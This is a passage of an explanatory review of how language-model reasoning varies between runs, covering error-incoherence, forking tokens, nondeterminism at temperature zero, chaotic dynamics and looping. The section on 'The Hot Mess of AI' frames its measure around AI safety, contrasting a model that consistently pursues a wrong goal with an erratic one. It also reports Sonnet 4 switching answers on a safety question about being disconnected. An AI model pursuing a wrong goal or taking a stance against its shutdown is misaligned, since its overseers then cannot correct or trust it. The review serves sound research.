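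| Source of variance | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the analysis could account for | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| of which differences between whole runs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| of which number of tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Unexplained remainder | 24.8% | 26.7% |

Most of the explained part comes from how hard the questions are and from which systems suit which tasks and questions. Repeating a test can still matter despite the tiny figures for whole runs, because those figures include only luck that raises or lowers an entire run. On a 100-question test, whole-run differences would account for only 1% of model B's variance, even though all of its variance is due to chance. The rest would be in the remainder, because B gets different questions right each time. Changes in a system's answer to the same question should end up in the remainder in ReasonBENCH too, so about a quarter of the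 variance is a better estimate of run-to-run variation than 1%. Some of that quarter may come from the grading, since another language model marks the examination questions.

ReasonBENCH also gives each system a "Run Noise" score, which is hard to interpret. By its definition, the scores should average at most about 1 across all systems if each has the same number of runs, but the published scores average 1.6 for models and 3.2 for strategies.

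Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Potatmitis and colleagues tried three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores were about as spread out at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more so, except in two combinations of strategy and task where every run scored 0% or 100%. They conclude that the random choice of tokens does not fully explain the variation, and leave other causes, such as how providers process requests together, for future work.

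GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were each run ten times at every reasoning-effort setting. Higher settings used more tokens but did not reliably raise scores or reduce variation between runs. However, with only about 50 to 100 questions per task, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Clearer prompts and better programs for extracting the answers raised scores. Direct answering rose from 10.6% to 31.3%, but its confidence interval widened from 2 points to 6, perhaps because a score near zero has little room to vary. The changes reduced bias by correcting a systematic error, but they did not make the model more consistent. In each of three same-family pairs, such as GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, the larger model scored higher on average and varied less.

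### What share of the error is variance?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models tend to fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. Their interest is in AI safety, since a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show up as bias, while one that behaved erratically would show up as variance. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence":

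error-incoherence = total variance / total error

For multiple-choice questions, let f be the probabilities that a model assigns to the options on one run. The error is −ln f(right), which is zero if the model gives the right option a probability of 1. Averaged over runs, it splits into two parts:

average of −ln f(right) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The distribution y puts all its probability on the right option. The model's typical prediction, f̄, is the geometric mean of its predictions, rescaled to add up to one. The first term is the bias, which the paper writes as bias squared, and the second is the variance.

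Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% on half its runs and 50% on the other half. The typical prediction is then 75%. The bias is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, and the average error is 0.40. The remaining 0.11 is variance, which makes up 28% of the average error, and this share is the error-incoherence.

Some models in the study answered with a letter instead of probabilities. For these models, the formula reduces almost exactly to how often the model departs from its own most common answer, divided by how often it is wrong. Model A scores 0% by this measure, and model B scores 100% because its most common answer to every question is right.

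Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, after a check with 100 showed that the overall averages settle at around 30. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes the effects of both the prompt changes and the random draw.

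They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and calculated the error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length across the models and tasks. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took. For Qwen3, the rise was nearly the same at every model size, even though larger models made fewer errors. Asked one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. (They picked this question because its variance was among the highest.)

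In Hägele and colleagues' paper, variance can arise even when tokens aren't chosen at random. They trained small networks to write out, number by number, the steps of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. They started the networks from 4,096 different points and used greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, so any variance came from the different starting points. Variance still made up a growing share of the error as the number of steps increased.

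### Does longer reasoning make answers less consistent?

Grouping questions by length also partly groups them by difficulty, because models write more about harder questions. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer chains. One LessWrong commenter called the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model repeats on every run counts as bias. Harder questions could have led models to make the same mistakes more consistently, which would have lowered error-incoherence.

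To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, though accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split runs by number of actions.

This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that length causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. Alternatively, a chain may grow long because the model is already wavering between answers. In the median split, length is a result of the run rather than something set in advance.

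Experimenters set the reasoning budget, so varying it comes closer to testing whether length causes inconsistency. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. That reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from naturally short runs to naturally long ones. Extra length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the inconsistency. However, companies don't disclose how their budgets work, so a larger budget may change more than the length.

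### A share can rise while errors fall

The most prominent objection is to the measure itself. In February 2026, the LessWrong user RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The model would hardly ever go wrong, but it would count as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance.

The same thing can happen at ordinary error rates. For SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues score each software test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes with probability p, its squared error divides up as

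1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table applies the equation to a model with the same chance of passing each test.

| Chance of passing each test | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

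A model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy makes a quarter as many errors and has less than half the variance, but its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%. High error-incoherence means only that the remaining errors are inconsistent. Model B's figure also depends on the formula, and is 60% here but 100% under the KL version. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless report that their main trends hold under either kind of measure.

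This matters most for claims about model size. As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. This is compatible with ReasonBENCH's finding that larger models vary less, because variance can shrink while its share of the total error grows.

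RobertM considers the evidence on model size mixed at best and notes that error-incoherence fell as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three experimental settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey in which a few people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence and coherence. Neither uses ordinary language models. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious summary, that greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce" incoherence on fixed tasks, fits the evidence better. Sohl-Dickstein also calls the link between incoherence and task length "extremely robust", and RobertM accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that result.

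Another author agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That author distinguished it from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single chain resemble one another. The authors revised their blog post, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even this single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The measure's main limitation for studying drift is that it compares only the runs' final answers. Two chains would get the same score whether their answers differed because of one early choice or many small errors.

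### Averaging removes variance but leaves bias

If the errors of separate runs are independent, averaging E answers divides the variance by E. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers and compared groups of the same size. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same.

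For a question with a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.19. Averaging more answers can't bring the error below 0.16. (Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, follows a different rule.) Averaging wouldn't reduce model A's error, because its answers are the same every time. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

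## Where in a chain is the final answer decided?

To find where runs begin to lead to different answers, researchers cut a finished chain short, have the model complete it many times, and compare the answers. If the mix of answers changes sharply when the cut moves past one word, the choice of that word affected the final answer. Comparing only the final answers of two full runs shows that they ended differently, but not where the difference began.

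### Restarting a chain at every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to every token of a chain. The model first wrote a base chain by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers listed the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these tokens in that position in turn and had the model write 30 random completions. A second model then extracted the final answers.

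Suppose the base chain for the earlier pen problem begins "Each pen costs 67p". For the token after "costs", the method might give these invented results:

| Next token | Probability | Ends at £2 | Ends at £1.96 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 60% | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| two (thirds of a pound) | 30% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| about | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 39.5% | 55% | 5.5% |

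The bottom row gives the chance of each final answer just before the model chooses the token. Repeating the calculation at every position produces a curve for each answer. Here the curve for £2, the right answer, drops from 39.5% to 10% when the base chain continues with "67". That makes "67" a forking token, meaning that choosing a different token at its position would sharply change the probabilities of the final answers. At most other positions, such as a choice between "pen" and "one", the curve would hardly move.

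Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find sudden jumps in these curves. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance that random sampling would reach the end of the base chain without drawing a token that greatly shifts the answers (by at least 42 percentage points if there are only two possible answers). Analysing one chain took about a million tokens, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks, all with GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

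| Task | Chains with a sudden change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
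| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 27% |

The survival rates look too low. Bigelow and colleagues report that in most chains without a sudden change, the model was confident of one answer throughout. That is hard to reconcile with an 80% risk of leaving the path on the coin task, where no chain had a sudden change. Thirty completions are a small sample, and a false alarm at any position lowers the survival rate for the rest of the chain. The method also weights each completion by its probability, even though likely completions are already sampled more often, so a few of them may dominate an estimate.

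Some forks occur where a reader would expect them. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model had to name the actress. It wrote "Mia Sara", an actress born on 19 June 1967, and nearly all completions from that point gave her as the answer.

Other forks look trivial. In one school maths problem, the model could write either an opening parenthesis or the word "by" next. The most common final answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by", and both were wrong. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples in which a small Llama model's greedy choice of a comma, a full stop or "The" began a solution that left out part of the problem. In one, a full stop after "$20 to copy" ended the sentence before it gave the number of copies. In each case, the second-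 or third-ranked token led to a correct solution. These examples are illustrations, and the experiment changed the network's preferences throughout the chain, so the single token may not explain the whole difference.

### Telling forks from sampling noise

If the true chance of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 completions has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Estimates at two neighbouring tokens will often differ by 13 points or more even if the true chance is the same at both. With 1,000 completions, the typical difference is about 2 points.

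In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement in these curves is sampling noise. They tested an ordinary model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 completions at every token for the ordinary model and at every sentence for the reasoning model. For two questions they drew 1,000. The disagreement between independent samples shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise should. With enough completions, the curves settled into long stretches that were flat or changed slowly, separated by occasional jumps.

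Most of the jitter in the curves estimated from fewer completions is therefore not evidence that the answer depends on every word. Bigelow and colleagues save computation by locating the jumps and averaging the estimates at neighbouring positions between them. With 30 completions per position, this is about as accurate as using 100, although it doesn't help at the largest forks. Their completions were at most 1,536 tokens long, so the results may not apply to the much longer chains of current reasoning models.

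### Why large forks have to be rare

The weighted average in the pen example is an instance of a rule that applies at every token. If a chain and its completions use the same sampling settings, then

P(success before the token) = Σ (probability of token w) × P(success after w)

In the example, 39.5% = 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%. The draw can raise or lower the chance of success, but the average change is zero, which makes the process a martingale. Averaged over all runs on a problem, the chance of success is therefore the same after 1,000 tokens as at the start.

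The chance of reaching a correct answer falls on average during failed runs. It rises on average during successful runs, as Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. Sorting runs by outcome is enough to produce both trends, so the decline in failed runs is not evidence that generating tokens makes reasoning worse.

The rule also implies that a token the model writes with probability q can lower the chance of success by at most 1 − q. If the model is almost certain to make a mistake, the chance of success is already low before the mistake appears in the text. Resampling can therefore locate the choices that make runs differ, but not an error that the model makes every time.

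The number of large changes is also limited. The average change at each step is zero, so the squared changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success at the start. This total is at most 0.25, and a change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to it. Chains can therefore contain at most about six such changes on average, whether they have 100 tokens or 10,000.

### Other measures of what matters

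Several other measures have similar names but measure different things. They include pivotal tokens, from Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024); critical tokens, from *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024); cliff tokens, from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026); high-entropy tokens, from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025); and thought anchors, from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025).

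| Measure | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Pivotal token | The chance of success rises or falls by at least 20 points |
| Critical token | The first token after which none of 64 completions succeeds, and the success rate stays below 5% |
| Cliff token | The chance of success falls by more than 10 points plus a margin for noise |
| High-entropy token | The model's uncertainty about the next token is among the highest 20% |
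| Thought anchor | Replacing a sentence with one of different meaning strongly changes the final answers |

Pivotal tokens aren't always mistakes. In one example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the model could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly with cross-multiplication. Pivotal tokens also aren't simply the improbable ones. In a GPT-4o solution shown in the report, the helpful choice of "negative" had a probability of 31%, while many tokens with much lower probabilities made little difference.

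Lin and colleagues found a critical token in nearly all of 200 failed chains. That was to be expected, since a chain that ends with a wrong answer must at some point run out of chances. The more informative result is that the critical token was not the token that human annotators marked as the error in 65% of GSM8K chains and 87% of chains from MATH, a harder set. Forcing a different token at that position raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. (Confusingly, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses "critical" for a token in a correct chain whose likely alternatives all lead to a wrong answer.)

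Cliffs tend to come earlier than critical tokens, when the chain can still succeed. Ko and colleagues examined 1,610 chains from seven small models and found 709 cliffs in 358 of them. They then generated new completions starting just before and just after the first cliff in each failed chain. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, 60% of the completions that started before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those that started after it.

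Many of the 709 cliffs are probably noise, however. Ko and colleagues report that between 38% and 82% of cliffs, depending on the model, fall on the greedy choice. They call some of these "deterministic" because the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Under their sampling settings, restarting just before such a token would always reproduce it. The true chance of success must therefore be the same before and after the token, so the measured drop is noise. Deterministic cliffs make up 48% of the total for Qwen3-8B and 22% for Llama-3.1-8B. If false alarms hit every kind of token in proportion to how common it is, about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and a third of Llama's are noise. The new completions also suggest noise. When they measured Qwen3-8B's cliffs on MATH problems again, the average difference was only 12 points, below the 18-point drop needed to qualify as a cliff.

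The evidence that unlucky draws do harm is stronger. For Llama-3.1-8B, tokens other than the greedy choice make up 5% of all tokens but 53% of cliffs. For Qwen3-8B, they make up 3% of tokens and 18% of cliffs. The remaining cliffs fall on greedy choices where the model's prediction was uncertain. Some of those may be real too, since a top-ranked token with a probability of 55% can still be wrong.

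### Uncertain tokens and important sentences

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but their measure doesn't look at the final answer. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.693 for an even choice between two. Of about a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems, half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain positions often held words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "thus", "suppose" and "wait". The tokens at the most certain positions completed words, formulas or code.

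In a chain of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 would count as high-entropy, but at most about six on average can change the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Most high-entropy tokens must therefore be choices between wordings or between equally good approaches. High-entropy tokens still matter a great deal for training. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust a 32-billion-parameter model only at these tokens, it scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than with training on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, and training only on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Reinforcement learning works by comparing alternatives, and a model rarely produces any at positions where one token is almost certain.

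*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) generates the start of a greedy chain, finds the token the model was least confident in, and samples 32 continuations from there. On AIME 2024, 83% of the branching points were within a key reasoning step or right after one. The most common tokens at these points were mathematical symbols, digits and variables, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that pieces of formulas are among the most predictable tokens.

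The formula for confidence may explain the difference. It averages the logarithms of the ten highest token probabilities, and the method chooses the position with the lowest average. For ten equally likely tokens, the average is −2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other nine share the rest, it is −6.1. With the formula as printed, the method would therefore select the positions where the model is most certain. It is unclear whether the program does the same, but in a test with one model, accuracy was 86% whether branching occurred at the lowest value, the highest value or the point of greatest entropy. The 83% is also weak evidence that confidence finds real forks, because the paper doesn't report what share of all tokens belong to key steps.

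A fork can also be easier to interpret when it is treated as a whole sentence. Bogdan and colleagues studied 10 correct and 10 incorrect chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on problems it solved 25–75% of the time. They sampled 100 completions at each sentence and compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step influenced the final answer more than those in which it calculated or recalled facts.

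Calculations matter most when researchers instead measure importance by interrupting the chain and forcing the model to answer at once. This tests what the model can already work out from the text, whereas letting it finish the chain shows which answer the text is likely to lead to. The two methods can give different results because a plan may determine the answer long before the model has done the calculation the plan calls for.

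These measures pick out different places in a chain. Pivotal and cliff tokens are most similar to forking tokens, because they also track what happens to the final answer. A critical token marks the point where the chain has become almost certain to fail. High entropy shows where the text could vary, whether or not the answer would change.

### Does the first guess settle the answer?

On easy questions, the answer may be fixed before the chain begins. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal values partway through a chain. They compared the probe with forced answers and with a second language model that read only the text. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond,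 which is harder, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

A probe might detect what the model is about to write instead of the answer it has settled on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and could not reproduce the early predictions. Just before the text first mentioned an option that was not the final answer, the probe picked that option 79% of the time and the final answer 30%, where chance is 25%. One of the experiment's controls failed, and the probe read only 64 tokens at a time. The result also fits a trend that Boppana and colleagues had already found. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the final answer stayed hard to predict until late in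 the chain, while in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 it was predictable early.

On harder problems, a model's first guess often changes. Bogdan and colleagues describe a chain in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits. The chance of success fell for several sentences as the model worked toward 20, then jumped when it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. That calculation gave 19. The model noted the conflict, checked its arithmetic, and explained why the first guess was wrong.

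Ko and colleagues describe a competition problem on which the model's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. The chance rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct a calculation. Of the chains with at least one cliff, 32% ended with the right answer, but some of those cliffs were false alarms, which makes recovery look easier than it is. Bachmann and colleagues looked only at correct chains on AIME 2024 and found sharp temporary drops in 18% of the chains from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and 40% of those from Llama-3.1-70B.

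Sometimes the answer seems to be decided only at the very end of the chain. In 20% of correct chains by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without reasoning training, the chance of success stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute these cases almost entirely to lucky guesses. They found no such cases in Qwen3-32B's chains.

### What remains of steady drift

The curves in *Forking Fast* have long flat stretches, which suggests that most tokens make almost no difference and a few make a large one, with some slow change in between. If every token pushed a chain a little off course, the curves would wander continuously. For example, a problem that starts with a 50% chance of success could, in principle, reach certain success or failure in 1,000 equal steps of 1.6 points, up or down.

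LeCun's formula already implies sudden failure, because the chance of success rises slowly as fewer risky tokens remain, then drops to zero at the first error. The resampling results also show that a chain can go wrong at a single token, but they contradict the formula's assumptions that every token carries the same risk and that no error can be corrected. They support Arbuzov and colleagues' idea that an error rate per decision is more useful than one per token, although their estimate that 5 to 10% of tokens are key decisions is far too high if it means decisions that move the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

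Some failures involve no fork. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.2-1B failed all 30 AIME 2025 problems, and its chance of success never rose above 5% in any chain. Likewise, forks can't explain why a model does worse on longer tasks if it starts them with a lower chance of success.

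## Does turning off the randomness help?

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so it should also remove any drift that the draw causes. This is an imperfect test, because a model at temperature zero often still gives different answers to the same question. Reasoning models that always take the most probable token also tend to get stuck in loops much more often.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

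Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, each in four versions. Every model answered every version five times at temperature zero. On a consistency scale where 1 means the answer never changed, the averages were between 0.86 and 0.88, or about two changed answers for every three sets of five.

Some of these changes may come from ordinary sampling, since some reasoning models ignore the temperature setting or, like o1-mini, don't offer one. Akimitsu also used a service that forwards requests to outside providers, whose hardware may differ. But answers vary even when one group controls the model and the machine. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at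 temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so a different order can slightly change the score of each token. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, the change may swap their order.

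The order can vary even when the question is the same. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation for this, which is that a graphics chip, or GPU, runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they arrive. Its reason is that the operations a language model uses to generate text don't normally work that way. If a GPU repeats the same multiplication of two matrices 1,000 times, it gives exactly the same result each time.

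The Lab instead blames the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. With a large batch, the software can give each of the chip's cores complete sums. Some cores would be idle with a small batch, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

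To prevent this, the Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. To add 1,000 values, for example, one kernel always uses three blocks of 256 and one of 232, even when a different split would be faster. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller Qwen3 model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, now builds on these kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

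### How much can rounding change a score?

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much these effects matter for reasoning models. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They repeated the tests with three number formats. BF16, a common choice, keeps between two and three decimal digits, FP16 keeps about three, and FP32 keeps about seven.

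| Standard deviation across 12 set-ups, AIME 2024 | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Response length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |

The 9.2-point variation from changing the hardware and batch size is very large. If the reasoning model had an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems, independently of the others, its score would vary about as much, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

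This happens partly because reasoning models often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Long chains also give such ties more chances to occur. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

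Running a model in FP32 doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differ.

Averaging many random runs can also make a score reproducible. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem in BF16, the reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. A single run at temperature zero may therefore give a less reliable score than the average of many random runs.

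These findings also help explain why ReasonBENCH's scores were often as spread out at temperature zero as at 0.7. When tokens have almost equal probabilities, rounding determines which one is chosen. That token may lead to a better or worse answer, so the findings do not show that rounding makes models worse.

### Hidden differences and sudden separation

Physicists have a name for processes in which tiny differences have large effects. A process is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, but two nearly identical starting points lead to very different paths. In the standard definition, the distance d between the two paths grows exponentially:

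d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.1, the distance grows tenfold every 23 steps. If λ is negative, the distance shrinks.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, then ran the original and changed versions with greedy decoding. They measured the angle between the two runs' internal values at each step (cosine distance) and used four other measures to compare whole stretches of the runs. They repeated the measurements on the meaning of the generated sentences, which a separate model turned into lists of numbers.

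In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens. During that time the change affected only the internal values, and the distance between the runs' values sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, which became part of the text for every later step, and the runs quickly diverged. The 1,000 Feynman texts were likewise identical for 102 tokens, then differed on his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in eight.

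Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text, could reach. When each position could attend only to itself, the change never spread. With a very short window, the runs separated almost at once. At intermediate lengths, they often did not separate at all, because the model wrote enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window. With a long window, they separated after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward.

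The evidence for chaos in the strict sense is weaker. The distance jumps when the tokens change, so an exponential curve fits it poorly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and they suggest counting the tokens until the first difference instead. But a sudden split doesn't require exponential growth. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight change can switch which one greedy decoding picks, even if that change didn't grow along the way.

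The researchers followed these paths in only one model, but repeated their layer analysis on a second, Phi-4-mini-instruct. In both models, attention and the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) could amplify small changes, while normalisation, which rescales the internal values, limited their growth. We can't tell from these results whether the separated runs reached different answers, or whether either answer was right.

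An earlier study, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, followed small changes from layer to layer in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" between layers m and n:

λ = ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|) / (n − m)

Here δ is the difference that the change makes at each layer. If a difference of 0.01 doubles over one layer, the exponent is 0.69, and if it halves, the exponent is −0.69. Li and colleagues found mostly negative exponents in the early layers and positive ones in the deep layers. They suggest that growing differences could explain why models invent facts, but they did not test this. In another experiment, they set the smallest 5% of values to zero at every layer, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This shows that the network is sensitive to damage, but not that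 a tiny difference at the start grows by itself.

Chaos and contraction are opposite accounts of why reasoning might be unstable. In chaos, small differences grow, so a rounding error can end up changing the whole text. Liao's Theorem A assumes contraction, where differences fade and the chain gradually loses information about the question. The same difference can't both grow and fade, so the two accounts don't simply add up to a stronger case for drift. They can be compatible if they concern different things. Two weather forecasts that start from almost identical data soon differ on individual days, yet today's weather barely helps predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Similarly, two runs could diverge in wording while the probabilities of their final answers stayed the same.

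### Why reasoning models loop

Greedy decoding has a more serious problem than small differences between machines. Pipis and colleagues, whose example of a model stuck on a letter puzzle appeared earlier, measured how often open reasoning models loop. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens, at least 20 times. They used the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. (At temperature zero, the 20 responses can differ only through effects such as rounding.)

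Every reasoning model looped at low temperature, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, the smallest distilled Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A distilled model is a smaller "student" trained on text from a larger "teacher". The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

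Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of them and 13% of the easier ones. Several ordinary models looped very little, though reasoning models from the same families looped a lot. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to loop from training text in which the writer often restates a fact or goes back to try again.

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. Since the students loop much more, Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the students learned are a key cause. In the letter puzzle, the researchers let the teacher take over just before the student's final loop. Under greedy decoding, the teacher escaped the loop and made substantial progress. Progress was therefore still possible from the student's text, but the student gave too little probability to the steps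 that would have helped.

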